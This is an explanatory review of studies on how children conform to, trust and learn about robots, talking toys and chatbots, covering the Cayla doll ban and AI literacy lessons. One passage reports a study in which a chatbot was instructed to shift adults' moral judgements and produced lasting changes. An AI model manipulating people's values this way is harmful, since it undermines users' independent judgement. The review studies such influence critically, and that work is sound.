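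Some accounts made it sound as if the children always gave in to the robots. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* quoted Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, as saying "they just followed the robots". Bower, writing for Science News, reported that children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers, but that figure is the share of the children's errors that matched the robots' answers, not the share of trials. If the university's scores refer to the critical trials, as the paper's statistics suggest, children gave the robots' wrong answer about 18% of the time, or roughly twice in 12 trials, and were right on most of the rest.

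The evidence is also somewhat weaker than a p-value of .002 implies. The paper's margin of error is about right for 516 independent answers, but the answers came from 43 children who each gave 12. If a few children followed the robots repeatedly and most never did, the true uncertainty is larger.

Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University raised two objections in The Next Web's *Scientists just ‘proved’ that it's easier to influence children with robots* (2018). Because the children never did the task with other people, nobody can tell whether robots influence them more or less than classmates do. The adults may also have resisted the NAO because it looks and sounds like a child rather than because it is a robot, so a fair test for adults would have compared the robots with real children.

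Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, explaining that it is hard to get children to act convincingly as fellow participants. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an older experiment that managed it, in which 85% of 3- to 5-year-olds and 42% of 6- to 8-year-olds went along with three classmates. Classmates may therefore be more persuasive than robots, though the two experiments could have counted conformity differently. The steep drop in conformity with age also matters for the doll study, which put 4-year-olds and 10-year-olds into groups of 12 to 14 children.

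On Cassell's second point, Vollmer said in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) that adults might have resisted the robots because they were small, even though the team had adjusted the robots' seats for each age group. Her paper adds that children may have deferred to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as proper participants. Paul Harris, Breazeal's co-author on the 2016 study, told Science News that it was unclear which of the robots' behaviours had swayed the children, and asked whether better movements and voices might eventually persuade adults.

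The line experiment gives better evidence than the doll experiment that children conform to machines, because it had more children, more trials and answers that were plainly wrong. But it does not confirm that a toy can change a child's view of hitting, because it tested perception and used three robots that agreed, which exert a kind of pressure that one doll cannot.

### Later experiments

Children don't always follow a robot's advice. In *Exploring Children's Strategies in Response to Robot's Advice During a Group Task*, Pusceddu, Sangineto and colleagues (2025) had groups of children play a cooperative game with one of two humanoid robots, NAO or iCub. The robot gave advice on the children's moves, which was sometimes wrong, and apologised for its mistakes. In most cases the children kept to their original move. After the robot had made mistakes, they followed its advice less and rejected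 it more. The robot was alone in this study, while each child had teammates, whose choices tended to match those of the most active player.

*Who will you imitate?* describes a school game in which a NAO robot performed some actions in an unusual way. Most participants said afterwards that they had imitated the robot, but video showed they copied the unusual actions less than they claimed. The researchers suspect that participants gave the answer they thought was right. Like Avery's praise for a doll he kept correcting, this mismatch is a reason to be careful with children's reports of their own trust.

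Cayla only stated an opinion, but other researchers have studied how teenagers respond to robots that give reasons. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot that argued for the right answer on six and the wrong answer on two. Students who used large language models more were more likely to adopt the robot's answer, particularly when it was wrong.

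Students ended up agreeing with the robot 94% of the time when it seemed certain, 83% when it was neutral and 71% when it seemed unsure. But the team varied the robot's certainty only on questions it answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether hesitation would make students less likely to accept wrong answers.

In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), the same three researchers had a robot defend a wrong solution to a geometry problem. All 22 students had already produced evidence for the right one. Three accepted the robot's solution at once, 11 more accepted it after a debate, and eight never did. The study had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show that a robot persuades better than a classmate making the same arguments. But most of the students who accepted the wrong solution did so only after hearing arguments, which suggests that Cayla's "I think it's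 OK", said without any arguments, was a mild test of how persuasive a talking machine could be.

The closest recent parallel to the moral questions is a study of adults. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. Their ratings became stricter or more lenient, as intended, and had moved further two weeks later. Discussions with a control chatbot did not change their ratings. The doll study lacked both a control partner that talked without trying to persuade and a later retest. Children might be easier or harder to persuade than adults, though.

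### The German ban on Cayla

Germany had banned Cayla by the time the doll paper appeared. The telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced on 17 February 2017 that it had banned the doll as a concealed surveillance device. German law prohibits devices that look like everyday objects and are particularly suited to recording people without their knowledge. The agency warned that such a toy could transmit a child's conversations without the parents knowing, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the manufacturer had not secured the wireless connection. It worked with distributors to take these toys off the market and took no action against parents who had bought one. Druga and Williams mentioned the withdrawal on the MIT Media Lab website later that year.

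The ban concerned eavesdropping, but BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* that hackers could use connected toys to talk to children as well as spy on them. It urged other EU countries to follow Germany. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still allowed networked toys in general. Three years later, it told Christmas shoppers that a toy is illegal if someone elsewhere can secretly access its microphone or camera (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020).

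## What lessons about AI change, and the advice for designers and families

Germany banned Cayla, while Breazeal's group tried teaching children how devices work, hoping they would then judge them better. Williams, Park and Breazeal explain in *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the children in their earlier studies were eager to play with AI but made faulty assumptions about what it could do, because nobody had taught them how it worked. The researchers therefore want children to start learning AI literacy as early as preschool, which means knowing enough about AI systems to use, question and judge them.

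### Training a Lego robot

The team tried this with PopBots, a kit that lets children build a small talking robot from Lego and a smartphone, then train it. In spring 2018, 80 children aged 4 to 6 used it in five classrooms at four schools in the Boston area. They trained the robot using a tablet that showed pictures instead of words, because many of them could not read yet. After a short introduction to programming, each class worked through three activities in groups, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each.

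The food activity introduced machine learning, in which a program picks up a pattern from examples. The robot had a list of 20 foods, with the colour, food group, calories and sugar content of each. Children dragged some of the foods into boxes for healthy and unhealthy ones, then touched an unsorted food to hear where the robot would put it. The robot gave that food the label of the sorted foods it most resembled. If a child teaches the robot that ice cream is healthy and bananas are not, the robot puts corn with the unhealthy foods, because corn is more like a banana than like ice cream. The robot has no other information about what is healthy, so it cannot detect the child's mistake.

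In another activity, children entered the rules of Rock-Paper-Scissors and played against the robot, which used their earlier moves to predict the next one. In the last activity, they taught the robot which tempos and chord patterns went with which emotions, and it altered their tunes to match.

The children answered ten multiple-choice questions about the three activities, and the median score was 70%. Seven of the questions had two possible answers and three had three, so a child who guessed every time would average 45%. The table compares the average scores with the scores expected from guessing.

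| Activity | Questions | Average score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 4 | 71.8% | 41.7% |
| Food | 3 | 71.5% | 44.4% |
| Music | 3 | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| All | 10 | 66.8% | 45.0% |

The children clearly understood something about the game and the food sorting, but on music they did about as well as if they had guessed. The team did not ask the questions before the lessons, so the children may have already known some of the answers, such as that scissors beat paper.

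### How the children's views changed

Before and after the lessons, the children used the monster game from 2017 to give their opinions of robots. At first, 62% were unsure whether robots were smarter than they were, and 60% were unsure whether robots were more like people or toys. Afterwards, fewer gave neutral answers. The share who said that robots can learn rose from 66% to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In *PopBots*, her thesis on the project, Williams (2018) concludes that children came to understand robots as "learning" machines, though most of them already thought so before the lessons.

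Answers changed significantly on only two of the five questions. Fewer children said that robots always follow the rules (p = .039), perhaps because the robot had seemed creative in the music activity. More said that robots are like adults rather than children (p = .001). Only the second change remains significant after correcting for testing five questions. That change is strange because the children had just built and taught a robot themselves. Perhaps it occurred because the robot also acted as a teacher, explaining each activity aloud and encouraging the children to try new things.

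The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much the lessons contributed to these changes. Children might have become more decisive just from answering the same questions twice.

The younger and older children ended up with different views of robots. More than half of the pre-kindergarten children, aged 4 to 5, said robots were smarter than they were, compared with 16% of the kindergarten children, aged 5 to 6. Yet 80% of the younger group said robots were more like toys than people, compared with 15% of the older group, so some of the younger children must have held both views.

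These differences are very large for an age gap of about a year. Seventeen of the younger children were in one private-school classroom, and only one of the other four classrooms had any younger children. The differences may therefore partly reflect what the children in the private-school class had heard about robots from each other or their teacher.

Children also kept some of their earlier ideas after the lessons. After finishing all the activities, a 6-year-old called Jane told a researcher that robots like these were just toys and that "the only real robots are in movies". When the researcher mentioned the robots in the lab, Jane said those weren't real either.

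### Did the lessons improve theory of mind?

Williams and her co-authors also make the bolder claim that learning about AI improved the children's theory of mind. Before the lessons, 55% of the children passed each of two standard false-belief questions. Later, 76.6% correctly answered a question about the robot's next move in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and 85.5% correctly said where the robot would put the corn. Of the 39 children who had failed one of the false-belief questions, 28 got the Rock-Paper-Scissors question right.

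The evidence does not support the claim. The team never repeated the original test, and no group went without the lessons. The later questions were also easier to get right by luck. A child who guessed would be right a third of the time on the Rock-Paper-Scissors question and half the time on the corn question, whereas passing a standard question also required a correct answer to a control question.

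The robot questions also probably do not test the same ability. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors question, children are told that the robot expects a girl called Sally to play paper, and are asked what it will play to beat her. A child who knows that scissors beat paper can answer without considering any false belief. The 39 children who had failed the earlier question did almost as well on this one as the whole group (72% against 77%), as one would expect if it measures something else. The corn question is closer to a test of false belief, because the robot has learned something false. But a child can solve it by matching corn to bananas, a comparison that Williams and colleagues use to illustrate how the robot talks during the activity.

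### Do children who know more see robots more accurately?

Perhaps surprisingly, the children who best understood the robot were more likely to see robots as similar to people. In the highest-scoring quarter, 73% said robots were more like people than toys, while 53% of the lowest-scoring quarter said they were more like toys. The paper's abstract also says the high scorers thought robots were smarter than themselves, but the difference on that question was not significant (p = .059).

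Age may explain part of this result. Kindergarten children scored slightly higher than the younger ones and were far less likely to call robots toys, so the top quarter may have contained more of them. The wording of the lessons may also have contributed. The researchers deliberately taught the algorithms through the robot's "mind", and many of the test questions asked what the robot "thinks". Children who did well had learned to talk about the robot this way, which may have made them more likely to call it more like a person. That answer isn't plainly wrong either, since the only other choices were "toy" and "in the middle".

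Older children have also drawn unexpected conclusions from programming. For *Inclusive AI literacy for kids around the world*, Druga, Vu and colleagues (2019) held workshops for 102 children aged 7 to 12 in the United States, Germany, Denmark and Sweden. In Denmark, those who had programmed Alexa said that "she likes and cares about us more now". Children at an American private school knew that people program robots and took this as a reason to trust them, because "robots are supposed to be programmed to tell the truth".

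Children may still treat a robot as a separate being after seeing how a person controls it. In MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends*, a researcher describes showing young children how a person operates a robot remotely and letting them try it. One boy then asked to teach the robot to make a paper airplane. When the researcher asked whether he meant the person controlling it, he said he meant the robot.

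Longer projects have made some children more sceptical. For *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding smart programs?*, Druga and Ko (2021) worked for four weeks with 52 children aged 7 to 12 in Massachusetts. The children trained their own models to sort text and pictures, then used them in simple programs. One girl's game guessed whether she had drawn a unicorn or a narwhal and showed how confident the model was. By the end, children were more doubtful about certain abilities of smart devices and gave more of the credit to the people who program them. But the before-and-after comparison leaves out part of the group, because some children missed the final session and snow cancelled it at a public school that served mostly immigrant families.

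The study with the most informative design is *How does my robot know who I am?* (DiPaola, 2021), a master's thesis that Breazeal supervised. It followed fourth- and fifth-grade students who had a social robot at home for two months. One group had no lessons, another learned how social robots work and how they affect society, a third learned to program a robot's conversation, and a fourth did both. The lessons gave students a clearer idea of what their robot could do, but all four groups used it about equally and found it equally likeable, intelligent and human-like. However, the students who had studied robots' effects on society found their robot significantly less trustworthy than the others did.

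Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, in *Learning Affects Trust* (2023), found small changes in the opposite direction. Over two days on Zoom, they taught children and parents from eight countries to program Alexa to calculate carbon footprints, then taught them how such technology affects society. The 27 children who answered the first survey averaged about 14 years old. Trust rose slightly in every major subgroup, but the increase was significant only among participants from the United States, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand (p = .046). These participants also rated Alexa less competent after programming it. The researchers ran so many comparisons that p-values this close to .05 are weak evidence. They also report that their earlier Alexa workshops produced no significant change in how trustworthy participants found Alexa.

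The content of the lessons may affect trust more than the amount taught. Participants in the Alexa workshops often said their trust changed because they learned where the device gets its information, which could reassure anyone who had imagined something worse. DiPaola's students learned about ethical problems, which gave them reasons for doubt.

Lower trust is not necessarily better, though, because a child who stops believing a device that is usually right will be wrong more often. None of these teams reports testing whether lessons help children tell a device's right answers from its wrong ones. To test this, researchers could have a device answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, then check whether children who had taken the lessons rejected more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

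### Chatbots that are wrong on purpose

A recent study shows how hard it is to tell what children mean when they call a machine trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build 119 chatbots based on language models. The learners wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and used sliders to set traits such as how confident it sounded and how openly it explained its limits. When a chatbot's instructions were vague, the software sometimes secretly replaced its replies with plausible but wrong ones, so the learners would have errors to find.

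After the workshops, the middle- and high-school students reported a better understanding of AI and of its tendency to make things up. The middle-school students had designed five of their 34 chatbots about hobbies and entertainment to give wrong answers, and another five to talk nonsense or go off topic. One student who had made a science chatbot and a deliberately false one called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. Another turned up the confidence on a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, so that its answers would still sound certain.

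The first remark came from a single student, but it shows a problem with asking children whether they trust a machine. The student knew the chatbot's answers were false but still rated it highly, and seems to have taken "trustworthy" to mean something like "reliable", as when an adult trusts a lock. Many of the chatbots were not especially reliable in that sense either. Ozturk and colleagues used another language model to rate how well the replies matched the students' designs, and the middle-school hobby chatbots scored lowest.

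Elementary and middle-school students also chose higher confidence settings, averaging 2.68 and 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.29 for high-school students. High-school students chose higher transparency settings, averaging 2.59, compared with 2.18 for elementary students and 2.28 for middle-school students. Younger children may see sounding certain as a sign of trustworthiness. But the three groups attended different programmes with different lessons, so age may not explain the differences.

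Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, looked more closely at what appear to be the same elementary-school children. Seventy-six pupils aged 7 to 9 brought in or chose a familiar toy and made an AI version they could talk to on a computer. About two-thirds wanted its personality to be warm, using words such as "kind" and "friendly", and few mentioned intelligence or knowledge. The most common rules were that it should not be rude or hurt anyone.

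Once the toys could talk, about 61% of the children's messages tested them, most often on who they were, what they knew or what they could do. Nineteen of the 68 children with usable conversations made a false statement to see whether the toy would agree. One insisted that the Very Hungry Caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, when in the story it eats them on Tuesday.

The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy failed to behave as a child expected. In 36, the toy had forgotten something or contradicted its own identity, while only seven concerned facts. The children usually corrected the toy in conversation, with remarks such as "Your name is Will", and changed its settings in only three episodes. Although they had written the toy's instructions themselves, they mostly treated its mistakes as they would a forgetful friend's. They may have done so for convenience, since typing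 a correction is quicker than reopening a menu.

### Advice for designers

Williams, Park and Breazeal recommend devices that children can train and whose workings they can see. Van Brummelen and colleagues note that people become frustrated when they expect an agent to understand flexible language and it accepts only certain commands, and they suggest agents that explain their own limits as a remedy. A speaker that says it did not understand the words, or that it has no information on the subject, tells a child more than one that merely declines to answer.

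Designers can also introduce information in steps. Druga, Vu and colleagues cite earlier research in which children worked out a robot's behaviour by physically testing their ideas. That research recommended adding new rules and behaviours gradually.

It is harder to tell where a toy's behaviour comes from when the toy uses a language model. A child may have chosen the toy's name, while the model generated a sister for it, a detail that will be lost by the next day. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the traits a child has set from details the model has generated, showing when the toy has saved a correction, and letting children inspect and change the toy's memory. Ozturk and colleagues propose separate indicators for whether a chatbot is following its design and whether its answers are correct. They also suggest having children compare a friendly chatbot that gives wrong answers with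 a cold one that gives right answers.

Some evidence supports designing machines to express uncertainty. Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners accepted fewer incorrect answers when a chatbot did so. Most of the other suggestions are based on problems researchers observed, and none of the studies compared a device that followed them with one that did not. Ozturk and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals have not been tested this way.

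### Rapport and influence

A harder problem for designers is that the qualities that help a child get along with a machine may also make the child easier to influence. Druga and Ko warn that agents become more persuasive as they become more lifelike, and ask how much children's ideas about machine intelligence could protect them from undue influence. In the 2016 experiment, one robot's attentive movements alone were enough to make most children consult it over the other.

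Breazeal has spent her career building rapport between people and machines. In "How to build robots that can live alongside us," a June 2025 episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, she said that people engage more deeply with a robot that appeals to them socially and emotionally, and do better as a result. She also warned that without AI literacy, people may rely too much on conversational systems or be manipulated "through the social emotional channels" without noticing. She was discussing robots and chatbots in general, not AI toys in particular.

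Breazeal builds boundaries into her robots. When people asked Jibo about subjects such as religion, it told them it was just a robot and they should talk to a person. Her group designed Tega, a robot for young children, as a playmate rather than a tutor, partly so that teachers would not see it as a rival. She said that children felt free to make mistakes in front of Tega and never confused it with a human friend. She also said she had never seen making a robot more human-like lead to better results.

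These boundaries address only part of the problem. The interviewer, Rana el Kaliouby, recalled that her son was in tears when Jibo was about to go offline, so a child can become attached to a robot even when it says it is a robot. DiPaola's students also kept the same emotional relationship with their robots regardless of what they had learned about them. And a child who knows that a robot is not a human friend may still believe what it says about animals or school rules. Jibo's designers could also decide in advance which subjects it should avoid, but this is harder for a toy that can talk about anything.

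### Lessons at school and at home

Breazeal told Pioneers of AI that AI education has to begin in childhood because children already use these systems and the systems are shaping them. She also gave a reason related to trust, which is that we assume a person who speaks well on one subject knows about others too, and this assumption often fails with AI. She wants children to build things with AI as well as use it, partly because many of them are frightened about the future and making something useful gives them hope. According to CSTA's *One Voice in CS* (2026), an interview with the computer science teachers' association, she is launching Day of AI USA, a programme that aims to train 20,000 teachers and reach a million students.

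Williams and colleagues say that a few hours in class did not override what children already believed, and recommend that children also explore AI at home. Parents may need lessons too. Druga and Ko suspect that parents understand the security risks of connected toys no better than their children do. But families can be hard to reach. Although 99 parent-child pairs signed up for Van Brummelen and colleagues' workshops, only 49 people completed any of the three surveys.

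Parents don't need technical knowledge to help a child question a talking toy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that children ask whether the toy is repeating something they told it or making something up, how it could know something about them, and whether it will remember later. These questions suit children who already like to test their toys. For older children, DiPaola's results support adding lessons on how these devices affect society, since those were the lessons that made students more cautious about a robot they still liked.
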